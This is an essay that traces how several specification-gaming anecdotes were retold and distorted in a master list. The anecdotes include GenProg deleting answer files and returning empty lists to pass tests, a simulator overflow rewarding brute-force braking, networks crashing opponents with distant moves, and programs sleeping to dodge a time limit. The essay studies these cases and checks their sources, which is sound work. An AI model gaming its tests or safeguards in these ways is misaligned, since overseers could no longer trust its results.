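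The error doesn't seem to have come from Janelle Shane. The master list credits her alongside the 2018 paper for several other stories, but not in the mushroom row. In April 2018 she retold many of the paper's anecdotes in *When algorithms surprise us*, a post on her blog AI Weirdness, but she left this one out.

The mushrooms were in the list by November 2018, when Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* described an "AI trained to identify toxic and edible mushrooms". So the summary most likely contained the mistake from the start, either because Krakovna introduced it when she shortened an entry for her list or because it was already in one of the older lists she merged.

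After explaining the alternating order, Hackaday's writer added, "This ended up being an unreliable model in the real world." The row doesn't mention any real-world use, and the networks ran in a simulation with invented seasons. The writer may only have meant that such a model *would* be unreliable, which is true, but the sentence reads as if someone had used it and it had failed. The article also introduces the master list as a collection of "scholarly references", so a reader would have little reason to doubt the claim.

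The version on Boing Boing, a group blog, instead changes the mechanism. The trainer alternates pictures of poisonous and harmless mushrooms, and the system might learn that "all odd-numbered data-points represent poisonous mushrooms". (In Lehman and colleagues' sequence, food comes first, so the odd-numbered items are the safe ones.) The writer presents this as something that might happen, so it isn't strictly a false report. But a system that goes by odd and even numbers has to keep track of its position, and removing one item from the sequence would make it wrong about every item afterwards. The rule in the table would recover after one or two mistakes, because it responds to the last reward.

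### What the pictures change

In the original story, the useful clue was in the order of the trials, not in any of the items, and the team had put it there without noticing. When the story is retold with pictures, it seems to be about image recognition, where a system picks up on the wrong feature of an image. Hackaday's next example is of that kind, a skin-cancer model that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. One commenter there, who was applying for a job in medical image analysis, wrote, "I keep thinking of these cases". The ruler case is very relevant to that job, much more so than the networks that ignored the food.

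The pictures also make the story harder to believe. An ordinary image classifier, once trained, keeps no record of the previous picture, so it can't exploit an alternating order. The food networks could, because they received a reward signal and their connections kept changing during their lives, but the row omits both facts. A reader who knows how image classifiers work might reasonably dismiss the row as a garbled rumour, although the incident behind it is real.

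The word "features" is misleading too, because it implies that edible and poisonous mushrooms looked different and that the networks failed to learn the difference. The program assigned the poison at random in each lifetime, so a network could find out what was poisonous only by eating an item and remembering what happened. Ellefsen and colleagues wanted to study that memory.

The row keeps some of the original lesson. A reader who decides to shuffle their data has drawn the right practical conclusion, since that is how the team fixed the fault. Lack of space is a poor excuse for losing the rest. The row's description is 29 words long, and an accurate one fits into 25: neural nets evolved to learn which items were safe to eat took advantage of food and poison alternating, and mostly ignored what they were shown.

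## The aircraft brake and the deleted answer files

The master list's summaries of two engineering stories went wrong by leaving words out, rather than by adding false details as the mushroom row did. In one story, Robert Feldt, a software researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, evolved programs to control a brake for landing aircraft. In the other, researchers scored a program-repair system against files of correct answers, and one of its candidate programs deleted the files.

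### A brake that seemed to work at once

The brake is a cable across the path of an incoming aircraft, which catches it with a hook. The cable then pulls tape off two drums while a computer adjusts the pressure on them. If the pressure is too low, the aircraft runs off the end, and too much pressure can injure the pilot or damage the aircraft.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt tried this in 1997 and expected evolution to need many generations. Nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, and they worked even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The fault was in how it calculated the force when the hook catches the cable. A large enough force made the calculation *overflow*, meaning the result was too big for the computer to store, and the simulator then sometimes estimated the force as zero. Controllers that braked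 with enormous force therefore seemed to put no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

The row "Aircraft landing" in *Specification Gaming Examples* reduces this to an "algorithm for landing aircraft" that created large forces "that were estimated to be zero". Feldt's programs only controlled the brake after the hook had caught the cable, but the row's wording suggests an autopilot. The row also omits the word "sometimes", which is one of the few clues to what went wrong inside the simulator.

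### Which kind of overflow?

Lehman and colleagues title the story "Floating Point Overflow Lands an Airplane", but in the text they explain that numbers too large to store "roll-over" to zero. Floating-point overflow and roll-over are normally different faults.

A 16-bit unsigned integer can hold values from 0 to 65,535. A larger value rolls over, meaning that the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 65,536. A force of 65,536 newtons would become 0, and one of 70,000 would become 4,464. The forces in an aircraft brake could easily exceed 65,535 newtons. The limit on the cable in Feldt's published experiments was 360,000 newtons, which would become 32,320.

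Floating-point numbers are stored in a form like scientific notation, and they don't roll over. Under the usual standard, a result that is too big becomes a special value, infinity. An infinite force exceeds every limit, so a controller that produced one should get the worst possible score. But a later step in the calculation can turn the infinity into a value that looks harmless.

| What happens in the simulator | Result | Does the force pass a check for "too high"? |
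|---|---|---|
| An unsigned integer goes past its maximum | A remainder, occasionally 0 | Yes, if the remainder is under the limit |
| A signed integer goes just past its maximum | A large negative number | Yes |
| A floating-point number goes past its maximum | Infinity | No |
| The program subtracts infinity from infinity | "Not a number" | Yes, if the check is "greater than the limit", which is then always false |
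| A C program converts an oversized floating-point number to an integer | Undefined, so possibly 0 | Possibly |

The last line would reconcile the heading with the text, and Feldt's simulator was originally written in C. Otherwise "floating point" may simply be a slip for "integer". The word "sometimes" fits an integer fault better than a plain floating-point one, because a number that rolls over comes out low only some of the time, whereas floating-point overflow gives infinity every time. (A remainder of exactly zero would be rare for arbitrary forces, but someone telling the story might well say "zero" for "next to nothing".)

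None of this makes the story doubtful, but a programmer who knows how floating-point numbers behave could conclude from the heading that the story can't have happened. The row is the safer version here because it has only "overflow errors".

### What Feldt published

The row's original source, Feldt's *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), is about systems in which several programs do the same job and vote, so that the others can outvote one that fails. This helps only if the programs fail on different inputs, so Feldt evolved 80 brake controllers with varied settings, tested each on 10,000 combinations of aircraft mass and speed, and compared their failures. He doesn't mention an overflow or any other fault in the simulator.

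His results do suggest that the fault was gone by then. Each of the 80 runs evolved 1,000 programs for 200 generations and tested each program on 25 simulated landings, for roughly 400 million landings in all. If enormous forces had still counted as zero, some of those runs should have found the loophole, as the first ones apparently did almost at once. Instead, the best controller failed 392 of the 10,000 tests and the worst failed 3,609. In his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, Feldt (2002) concluded that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

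The 2018 account by Lehman and colleagues doesn't explain how a recorded force of zero could earn a good score. Under the rules in the 1998 paper, a controller got a heavy penalty if the aircraft was still moving after 335 metres, however gentle the ride. Zero force doesn't stop an aircraft, so to score well under those rules, the simulated aircraft had to slow down while the simulator recorded no force on it. This could have happened if one part of the program moved the aircraft and another calculated the strain, and only the second part overflowed. Or perhaps the 1997 version didn't yet penalize overruns.

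They also put the aircraft on a carrier, whereas Feldt's papers describe a runway system with requirements from a US Air Force specification. The 335 metres of tape would be about as long as the largest carriers, and heavy bombers don't land on carriers. The 1997 set-up may have been different, but it seems more likely that someone heard "hook and cable" and thought of a ship. The mistake doesn't affect the point of the story, but it shows that an account from the man who ran the experiment, checked by dozens of co-authors, can still have the wrong setting.

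Feldt returned to the brake problem in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999). He analysed 400 controllers, found that none had ever exceeded the force limit on the cable, and suggested that the client could perhaps buy a cheaper one. Many of the same controllers failed for putting too much force on the hook or the pilot, so the simulator was registering large forces. This counts against the suspicion that forces on the cable were rolling over to zero, which would also have kept them under the limit. A simpler explanation is that stopping the aircraft didn't take enough force to exceed the limit. The most energetic aircraft in the tests carried 88.1 million joules, and stopping it in the target distance of 275 metres takes an average force of about 320,000 newtons, which is under the cable's limit even before two drums share the load.

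He returned to the problem in *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (1998), with 435 controllers. As in the other two papers, he lists effects that the simulator ignores, such as inertia in the hydraulics and stretch in the tape, but reports no overflow. We wouldn't expect him to list a fault he had already repaired.

The most promising place to look for a record is a longer technical report, *An Experiment on Using Genetic Programming to Generate Multiple Software Variants* (1998), to which Feldt sends readers for details of the experiment. Its abstract covers only the 80 controllers and how differently they failed. In the 1998 journal paper, Feldt warns that it is "crucial" for the evaluation environment to be free of errors, because every program is judged in it. The warning is weak evidence of an actual fault, since anyone designing such an experiment might make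 the same point. Feldt also goes on to make a general argument about shared weak points, comparing the environment to the specification in the older way of building voting systems, where separate teams of programmers all work from one specification and an error in it can affect every version.

For now the story depends on the word of Feldt, who co-wrote the 2018 collection. The mechanism is plausible and the later results fit it. Outsiders can't tell from the published descriptions which kind of overflow it was, but Feldt might remember, and anyone with the old simulator could check.

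### The missing answer files

The repair system in the second story is GenProg, which evolves changes to a faulty program until the program passes a set of tests. *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, by Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, describes negative tests, which trigger the bug, and positive tests, which represent what the program is required to do. A candidate repair that passes more tests is likely to have more offspring.

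In some experiments, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues report that, after several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers looked at these programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted all the target files when it ran. With the files missing, the scoring function gave perfect scores to that candidate and all of its peers.

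In the master list, GenProg "learns to delete the target output files and get the program to output nothing". The longer account doesn't present deleting the files as GenProg's strategy.

The letter-sorting arm from earlier shows the difference. A controller that tips the tray onto the floor gets its own perfect score. Its copies tip the tray too and outscore the controllers that don't, so tipping spreads. Now suppose a camera counts the letters left in the tray, and one controller swings the arm too wide and knocks the camera over. If the system counts a blank picture as an empty tray, that attempt scores 100, and so does every later attempt, even one in which the arm never moves. The controller that broke the camera scores no higher than those that follow it, so its offspring have no advantage over theirs.

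The deleted files were like the broken camera. Whether deletion could have *become* a strategy depends on whether and when the experimental set-up restored the files.

| When the files come back | Who gets a perfect score | Does selection favour deleting them? |
|---|---|---|
| Never | The deleter and everyone tested after it | Only over candidates tested earlier in that generation |
| At the start of each generation | The deleter and everyone tested after it in that generation | Somewhat, because others need to be lucky in the order of testing |
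| Before each candidate | Only candidates that delete the files | Strongly |

If 40 candidates are tested one after another and the 15th deletes the files, the first 14 keep their ordinary scores and the other 26 get perfect ones. If the system then picks a parent at random from those 26, it is 25 times as likely to pick a candidate that didn't delete the files as the one that did. If the files stay missing, all 40 candidates in the next generation get perfect scores, and the scores no longer distinguish one candidate from another.

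Since the program's peers also got perfect scores, the incident can't have happened under the arrangement in the last line. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether the deletion recurred or whether the program's offspring went on deleting files. They may have, but the account supports only that a program did something destructive by accident and the scoring function rewarded it and its peers.

The distinction affects what an engineer should do next. Restoring the files before each candidate runs would stop one program's accidental deletion from spoiling the scores of the others. But only the program that deleted the files would then benefit, so selection could favor programs that delete them. It would be safer to keep the files where candidates can't reach them, or to score a missing file as a failure.

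Whether the deletion was learned or accidental also affects how the story reads as a warning. "Learns to delete" suggests that the system found the answers, tried removing them and kept doing so because it was rewarded. An engineer who believed that would expect the same trick in any run where the files were within reach. If the deletion was an accident, the engineer would expect it only when a mutation happened to produce the right command, which could be very rare. The result still fits the definition of specification gaming, because broken programs satisfied the stated objective, even though it took little selection to produce it.

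### Where the two versions come from

The second half of the row's sentence, about getting the program to output nothing, isn't in the 2018 account. That detail suggests a slightly different mechanism, in which the scoring function treats a missing file as an empty one, so only an empty output matches it. If so, the candidate's peers would have scored perfectly only if they also printed nothing. Badly broken programs often print nothing, so the two versions may describe the same event. They may also describe two events, or one may be a simplified version of the other, made for a talk.

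The collections cite different documents for the story. Lehman and colleagues cite a four-page conference paper from 2010 by Eric Schulte, Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, on repairing programs by evolving assembly code. The row cites a three-page paper that Weimer published in 2013, "Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms". It has the test and the solution in quotation marks: "delete trusted-output.txt, output nothing". Those words aren't in the 2018 collection, so the row's writer must have got them from somewhere else, perhaps Weimer's paper or James Koppel, who shares the credit for the row. Weimer could have told the story in both papers.

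The citations alone don't establish which paper, if either, mentions the peers, so that detail rests on the 2018 collection. The collection is a good source for it, because Schulte, Forrest and Weimer are among its authors and the detail makes the story less impressive as an example of cunning. Someone embellishing the story would more likely have left it out.

### The empty list

The sorting story, by contrast, loses little when shortened. MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list.

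The test correctly counted the empty list as being in order. A list is in order if no item is greater than the one after it, and a list with no items can't break that rule. But a sorting program must also return the same items it was given. If the input is 3, 1, 2, the outputs 1, 1, 1 and 7, 8, 9 are in order too, and a program that always printed either of them would have passed the same test. Also checking that the output contains exactly the items in the input would rule out all of these and leave only 1, 2, 3. In Forrest and colleagues' terms, the positive tests had left out a requirement.

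Unlike deleting the files, returning an empty list is a strategy. A candidate that does it passes because of its own output, its offspring inherit the behaviour, and it scores higher than rivals that try to sort properly and sometimes fail. The row describes this correctly.

Lehman and colleagues attribute the tests to researchers at Lincoln Labs, but no author of the 2018 collection lists that affiliation. The people who built GenProg may have taken part in the evaluation or heard about it from those who did, in which case the story isn't quite the "first-hand" account that the abstract promises. Both collections cite Weimer's 2013 paper for the story. The row again has a quotation, "always output the empty set", that isn't in the 2018 text.

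The two program-repair rows leave out a third GenProg story. To stop programs from running forever, researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time but would have exceeded a limit on elapsed time. It isn't clear that this improved their scores. A program that sleeps forever never gives an answer, so it would presumably fail its tests, and Lehman and colleagues mention only that it stayed within the limit. The loophole may have been in the safeguard and not in the scoring.

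### The repairs that followed

After the three stories, Lehman and colleagues add that "in all cases" the researchers eventually got "debugged, improved programs" by correcting the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. Neither row in the master list mentions this. As with Ofria's digital organisms, the list stops at the failure, and the format makes the omission more misleading because each row ends with the word "Solution" followed by the trick. Someone who knew GenProg only from these rows could reasonably think that it never repaired a program.

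With its ending restored, the story of the empty list shows an easy way to discover that a test suite is incomplete. The programmer had checked that the output was in order but forgotten to check that it contained all the original items, and the first candidate program to exploit the gap revealed it. Human programmers rarely expose this kind of gap, because they know what sorting is for and wouldn't think of submitting a program that returns an empty list.

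The ending also calls for caution, because it covers three incidents in one sentence and "eventually" could mean one correction or twenty. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many loopholes the researchers had to close before a real repair appeared, or how they checked that the final programs were correct and not just better at passing the tests. Both details would help anyone deciding how far to trust an automatic repair.

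## The collapsed carbon atoms and the tic-tac-toe crash

For the aircraft brake and the deleted answer files, the master list at least cites papers about the systems involved. For two other stories, one about a search for new forms of carbon and one about a tic-tac-toe program in a university class, it cites only the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. These citations are in one way better than those for Ofria's organisms or the mushrooms, because a reader who follows the link will find the story. But the collection cites no earlier account of either incident.

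### Every atom at one point

William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who hoped to find a new structure similar to the *buckyball*, a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms. Stable arrangements of atoms have low energy, and the physicists had a "well-vetted" model for calculating the energy of any arrangement. Punch used the model as the fitness function for an evolutionary algorithm.

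The algorithm produced arrangements with very low energy, in which all the atoms were at the same point. The irritated physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed this. The physicists changed the model to stop atoms from sharing a point. The next run again produced very low energies, this time by violating a different physical law, which Lehman and colleagues don't name. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

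The row in *Specification Gaming Examples* covers only the first failure. The list left out a happy ending for both Ofria's organisms and GenProg, but here it leaves out an unhappy one, which makes the fault look easier to fix than it was. This row also gives "Lehman et al" as the authors and doesn't mention Punch, the one person a reader could write to about the story.

The task was realistic. *Molecular geometry optimization with a genetic algorithm* describes a search that started from random positions and found the buckyball, using an energy model that evidently didn't reward collapse. Researchers still use such searches. In *Machine-Learned Bond-Order Potential for Exploring the Configuration Space of Carbon* (2025), a team ran one to test whether its new energy model could predict stable clusters. Punch's algorithm unintentionally tested the physicists' model in much the same way.

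A model can pass many tests and still have this fault. Real atoms repel each other strongly at very short distances, but a formula only has to reproduce this at the distances that come up in use. One well-known formula gives the energy of two atoms at distance *r* as *A*e^(−*Br*) − *C*/*r*⁶. The first term is the repulsion, which never exceeds *A*, and the second is the attraction, which grows without limit as *r* shrinks. An energy barrier keeps the atoms apart at ordinary distances, but at shorter distances than the barrier the energy falls towards minus infinity. Physicists who start from sensible structures may never cross the barrier, whereas an algorithm that places atoms at random can start with two of them already too close. Lehman and colleagues don't say which formula Punch's partners used, so this is only one possible explanation.

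Collapse can be energetically favourable even if the energy stays finite. Suppose that two atoms at zero distance release as much energy as two bonded atoms. In a buckyball, each atom has three neighbours, which makes 90 bonds. With all 60 atoms at one point, each has 59 neighbours, which makes 1,770 pairs, so collapse releases almost 20 times as much energy. But in many models of carbon, a bond gets weaker as its atoms gain neighbours, so whether collapse is favourable depends on how much weaker the bonds get.

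| Assumption about the model | Energy gained by a buckyball | Energy gained by collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Every neighbour counts in full | 90ε | 1,770ε |
| Bond strength is divided by the square root of the number of neighbours | 52ε | 230ε |
| Bond strength is divided by the number of neighbours | 30ε | 30ε |
| Atoms at zero distance repel each other | 90ε, or less if bonds weaken | None |

Collapse scores best in the first two cases, ties in the third and scores worse in the last. The calculation therefore supports the story only if the model had a fault that favored collapse, and there is no evidence of such a fault apart from the story itself.

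### A move a hundred thousand squares away

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate class on artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin. For the final project, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against each other on an infinitely large board. Most of the programs searched through possible moves. One entry was a neural network evolved with SANE, a method previously used for the board game Othello. The network took the position as input and output its move.

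The networks had exponential output units so that they could cover a wide range of coordinates. According to Lehman and colleagues, networks that opened with an extremely distant move won many games. The opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

Exponential units make this easy to believe. Such a unit adds up its inputs and raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of the sum. If the sum is 6, the result is about 403. If a mutation doubles the strength of the connections, the sum becomes 12 and the result is about 163,000. A single mutation could therefore take a network from a fairly distant move to an absurdly distant one.

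An opponent that stored every square of the board, including the empty ones, would need 10 billion squares for a board that reached coordinate 100,000 in both directions. At one byte each, that is 10 gigabytes, and a desktop computer of the time typically had a few dozen megabytes of memory. Even a move at coordinate 8,192 would fill 64 megabytes. But a student's program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed just one more entry, however far away the move was, and would have kept playing. The phrase "a lot of wins" is consistent with some opponents having stored the board this second way.

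The account is less clear about where the evolution took place. For selection to favour distant moves, opponents had to crash while the network was still evolving. The network's author may have practised against copies of classmates' programs or written a practice opponent with the same weakness. If the crashes happened only in the final competition, the distant move was a side effect of the exponential units that happened to win, and evolution did not select for it. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution "discovered" the move, which implies crashes during training, but they don't describe the training.

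They also call the distant moves "non-existent", perhaps because the squares weren't yet in the opponents' memory. In the master list this has become "invalid moves". On an infinite board every empty square is a valid move, so the network won within the rules, and the students whose programs crashed had failed to handle a legal position. If the moves had been invalid, the referee should have rejected them, and the fault would lie with the competition software. The list entry omits both the infinite board and the five-in-a-row rule, so a reader may well picture a nine-square board, where a distant move would have to be invalid.

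### What a checker would need

The journal version of the collection adds no names, dates or references to either story. Someone trying to check them would have the following details.

| | Carbon | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Not given | 1997 |
| Named person involved | Punch | Miikkulainen, who taught the class |
| Other possible witnesses | The physicists, unnamed | The network's author and the other students, unnamed |
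| What decided the score | An energy model, unnamed | Winning games; few details of the rules |
| Code | Not available | Not available |
| Results | No coordinates or energies | No game records |
| How often it happened | In two successive versions of the model | "A lot of wins" |

The tic-tac-toe story should be easier to check, because it has a date and a place and happened in front of a class. Students whose programs crashed had no reason to flatter the winner, so even one of them would be a good second witness. Old course pages or a list of results might also survive. To check the carbon story, someone could ask the physicists, who may remember the end of the collaboration differently, or look for a student's thesis on the project. The two quoted questions are probably the least reliable part of that story, since people tend to improve dialogue when they retell it.

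Two apparent second witnesses add little support for the story. David Moriarty, who developed SANE with Miikkulainen, is a co-author of the collection, but it also includes a story about a robot arm from his own work, so we can't tell from his co-authorship whether he saw the tic-tac-toe games. Clune, who told the story on the podcast, was one of the collection's organizers, so his version isn't independent.

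A similar story, under the same heading as Punch's, is better documented. Marc Schoenauer's team tried to infer the structure of underground rock from echoes, and the algorithm produced high-scoring layouts that made no geological sense. Lehman and colleagues cite a published paper for this and quote an expert's verdict from it. Readers can look up that verdict, but they have no such source for what the physicists thought of the collapsed carbon.

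### From "could have" to "did"

The calculations about carbon and memory show that the events were possible. They can't show much more, because a false story from an expert would probably pass the same tests. Someone who understands energy models and half remembers a failure will fill the gaps with plausible details.

Checking a story's arithmetic is more useful for catching false stories than for confirming true ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 98 out of 100 true stories pass this plausibility check, and so do 80 out of 100 false ones told by experts. A reader who was 80% sure of a story before the check should be about 83% sure if it passes and about 29% sure if it fails.

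As with Ofria's organisms, rebuilding the experiment could show how easily the trick evolves, but not what happened in Austin in 1997. Game records from the class could show what happened there, even if nobody managed to repeat the result.

### The robots behind the food

Only one detail in the collection is labeled "personal communication", which normally means that someone told it to an author privately and readers can't look it up. It concerns small robots that had to find food and avoid poison, both marked by red lights, and that could signal to each other with blue lights. The researchers expected competing robots to keep their blue lights off to avoid giving away the food. According to Lehman and colleagues, some robots lit up anyway, but then drove behind the food, which hid their light from the others.

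Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, describe a different way of hiding the food. They simulated 100 groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square. Only eight robots could feed at once, so each did better if the others stayed away. At first the robots lit up at random. Because they gathered at the food, the blue light was strongest there and attracted more robots. Over 500 generations, the robots evolved to light up less near the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% never lit up there, but 11.2% still lit up there more than half the time.

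Mitri and colleagues attribute the remaining light to weak selection. Once blue light became a poor guide to the food, robots were less attracted to it, so a robot lost little by lighting up. They don't mention driving behind the food in their results or discussion. Mitri gives the same explanation in the chapter on competing robots in her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009).

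The robots may still have hidden. Some that kept lighting up could have done so from behind the food, which was a metre from the corner of the arena. Mitri also mentions that robots feeding around the food blocked its red light, so objects in the arena could block a signal. The 2018 account doesn't specify whether somebody saw the behaviour in the simulator or in the physical robots that later ran the evolved controllers.

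The label also doesn't include the name of the person who reported the detail. It was probably Sara Mitri or Laurent Keller, since both are co-authors of the collection. The label would fit the carbon and tic-tac-toe stories equally well, because they also depend on what somebody told the organizers. Since it appears on only one detail, readers could easily conclude that every other story has firmer evidence.

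The 2020 version keeps the label, still without a name. The master list has no row for the robots, so the label could not have been lost there. A later writer could easily drop it, because the passage cites the robot papers at the start and gives the label at the end. Someone looking for a scholarly source would be tempted to cite the 2009 article, just as the master list cites a 2001 paper for Ofria's organisms. The mistake would be harder to spot here, because a reader who opened the article would find robots that concealed food from their competitors, and might not notice that they did it by lighting up less.

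### Would the stories have been lost?

Lehman and colleagues argue that word of mouth is "prone to error and outright loss", and that somebody should write the stories down. This argument is strong for Punch's and Miikkulainen's stories. Few people keep coursework for twenty years, and a collaboration that ends in irritation is unlikely to produce a paper. Without the collection, an outsider might have heard the stories third-hand or not at all, and wouldn't have known whom to ask.

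Writing a story down also makes its errors easier to find. Mitri's article gives the usual mutation rate as 0.1 in its account of one extra experiment, but the thesis gives 0.01. Anyone can notice the discrepancy because both figures are in print. It would have been lost if the only record were a conversation at a conference.

The organizers wanted to validate the stories as well as preserve them, but their argument for validation is weaker. They write that experimenters are "well-situated to objectively report on their subjective experience of surprise". That is fair, but hardly anyone doubts that Punch was surprised. It is harder to know what the energy model did with two atoms at the same point, and people can remember being surprised after they have forgotten the code.

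Publication also has a drawback, because once a story has a citation, people can repeat it without asking the witness. It would have helped to ask by email which energy model was used, what year it was, who wrote the network, and whether anyone still had the files. If the organizers asked, they didn't print the answers. Even reporting that nobody had the files would have saved later readers the search. The organizers could also have put all the submissions online in the witnesses' own words. That would have preserved the ones they turned down, which are still as easy to lose as they were before the call for submissions.

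## The soccer robot, the football throw-in and the circling bicycle

In the master list, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to reach it and "vibrate touching it as fast as possible". The row lists Ng and colleagues as the authors. Its original source, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), is a theoretical paper about which extra rewards are safe to give a learning program.

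The detail about Mitri's robots hiding behind their food is still labeled "personal communication". The soccer story probably also began as something one researcher told another, but in the master list it looks like a published result from Ng's team.

### Whose robot was it?

*Reward shaping* means giving a program extra rewards for steps toward its goal. A soccer player that starts with random moves may never score, so if only goals earn a reward, it has nothing to learn from. A small reward for reaching the ball lets it start learning. But the small rewards may be easier to collect than the large one.

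In their abstract, Ng and colleagues say they will explain some "well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping, which suggests that researchers already knew about these failures. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides for a University of Toronto course, Klassen (2016) describes Ng and colleagues' experiments as evaluations of potential-based rewards, the safe kind that they recommend, which doesn't include a plain reward for every touch of the ball.

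Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a book on such failures, attributes the robot to a different person, Astro Teller, who now runs Google X. In *AI Alignment with Brian Christian of 'The Alignment Problem'*, an episode of the podcast The Closed Session, Christian said Teller was a graduate student at Stanford, using reinforcement learning to build a player for the RoboCup soccer competition. The player earned roughly a hundredth of the value of a goal each time it won the ball. It learned to approach the ball and vibrate its paddle, taking possession about 50 times a second.

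Teller did enter RoboCup, with David Andre. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes their team of eleven simulated players for the 1998 tournament, and several details differ from Christian's account. The paper lists Teller at Carnegie Mellon University. He and Andre created the players with genetic programming, which breeds programs by selection, rather than reinforcement learning. The players had no paddles. Each player's program ran every 100 milliseconds and chose to turn, dash or kick, so it could touch the ball at most ten times a second.

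Christian's fraction does match Andre and Teller's scoring, and may come from it. They scored their teams on a list of achievements, from getting near the ball to winning the game, and made each one outweigh all the lesser ones combined. Kicking the ball was worth up to a hundredth of a point, and a goal was worth a whole point.

Under these rules, though, a vibrating player would have gained very little, because a player's kicking score was capped at a hundredth of a goal for the whole game. If every touch had earned that much, ten touches a second would have been worth a goal every ten seconds.

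A longer version of the paper, which Andre and Teller wrote before the tournament, includes a rule that would have dealt with vibrating directly. To get the best kicking score, a player had to kick the ball repeatedly and make it roll a minimum distance, just out of kicking range. A player that stayed on the ball and tapped it wouldn't qualify. The rule looks like a fix made after watching a player vibrate, but Andre and Teller could also have thought of it in advance. Neither version mentions a vibrating player, and the published one leaves out the rolling rule, so a reader who checked only that version would miss the best clue.

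Christian may also have been describing an earlier project of Teller's, which would explain the paddle and the reinforcement learning. Either way, his account is second-hand. Andre or Teller could say which experiment it was and whether the player was a physical robot or a simulated one.

Ng's team could have heard the story from Andre, because he, Ng, Harada and Russell all worked in the Computer Science Division at Berkeley. If he told them about it, their paper is fairly good evidence, because they wrote it soon after the tournament and could question a witness. But they didn't see the robot do it themselves. The row has one column for authors, and readers will naturally assume that the people listed there ran the experiment, so someone who wanted to know how often the vibrating happened would write to Ng instead of Andre.

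### A goal from a throw-in

The row "Football" describes a player that is supposed to score against a goalkeeper, one on one. Instead, it kicks the ball out of bounds. The goalkeeper, as the only opponent, has to throw the ball in, which leaves the player a clear shot at the goal.

*Specification Gaming Examples* gives the original source as the 2019 paper on Google Research Football, a simulated game for training programs, and adds "[Presentation at AAAI]" after the title. AAAI is a large conference on artificial intelligence. The link leads to the paper, not to a recording or slides of the presentation. The row credits Michael Cohen, who may have heard the story at the talk, but doesn't link to anything he wrote.

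The preprint went online in July 2019 and the conference met in February 2020, so the first version of the paper can't include anything the researchers noticed in between, although a later version could. A reader who saw only the link could still easily assume that the story had been peer reviewed. The only warning is the three words in brackets, and the soccer row doesn't have even that.

The trick depends on the exercise having so few players. In a full match a defender would take the throw and the goalkeeper would stay in goal. The goalkeeper also has no teammates to throw to, which may be how the player gets the ball back, though the row has no explanation of this. Also missing from the row are the learning method the researchers used and how many players found the trick.

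Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on what the exercise was for. The player scores within the rules, and a human coach would value a striker who could reliably lure the goalkeeper to the touchline. The player got around the task if the designers wanted it to learn how to beat a goalkeeper, but it did well if they only wanted goals. The row says "is supposed to", but we can't tell whether that was the researchers' view or the listener's. Ending each attempt when the ball goes out of play would remove the trick.

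### Where did the bicycle go?

The third story is at least credited to the right people, Randløv and Alstrøm. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), they had a program learn both to keep a simulated bicycle upright and to ride it to a particular place. While learning to balance, the program could turn the handlebars left, right or not at all, and could shift its weight in the same three ways, which made nine possible actions. In a short survey of shaping, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) cite the work for using shaping to teach an agent to ride to a goal, and they don't mention circles. The master list includes the story because of something that went wrong along the way.

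According to the row, the program was rewarded for not falling over and for making progress towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away. It learned to "circle around the goal in a physically stable loop". Both this row and the soccer robot's credit Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a page mainly about a story for which he could find no primary source.

Christian told the bicycle story too, in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*. In his version, the researchers come back from a long weekend to find the program riding in circles as quickly as possible. Parr (2024) gives another version in *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides from Brown University. There the bicycle gets an extra reward for balancing, and Parr warns that it may go in circles forever if turning towards the goal risks a fall. He names no researchers and seems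 to be describing a type of mistake rather than reporting an event.

| | *Specification Gaming Examples* | Christian | Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reward | Staying upright and making progress | Making progress | Balancing |
| Penalty for moving away | None | None | Not mentioned |
| Where it circles | Around the goal | Not specified | Not specified |
| Why it circles | The loop is stable | It is easier than riding straight | Turning may be risky |

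The first two versions share a mechanism. Suppose that the program earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing when it moves away. On each lap of a circle, it earns the difference between its greatest and smallest distances from the goal. That difference is the circle's diameter if the goal is outside the circle, and twice the distance from the goal to the centre if the goal is inside. Here are the results for a circle with a radius of 10 metres.

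| Distance from the goal to the circle's centre | Nearest and farthest points | Points per lap, no penalty for retreat | Points per lap, equal penalty for retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10 m and 10 m | 0 | 0 |
| 5 m | 5 m and 15 m | 10 | 0 |
| 500 m | 490 m and 510 m | 20 | 0 |

A circle centred on the goal is the only circle that earns no reward, because the bicycle never gets closer to the goal. The row still includes the rule about moving away, so a careful reader can tell from the row alone that its last few words are probably wrong.

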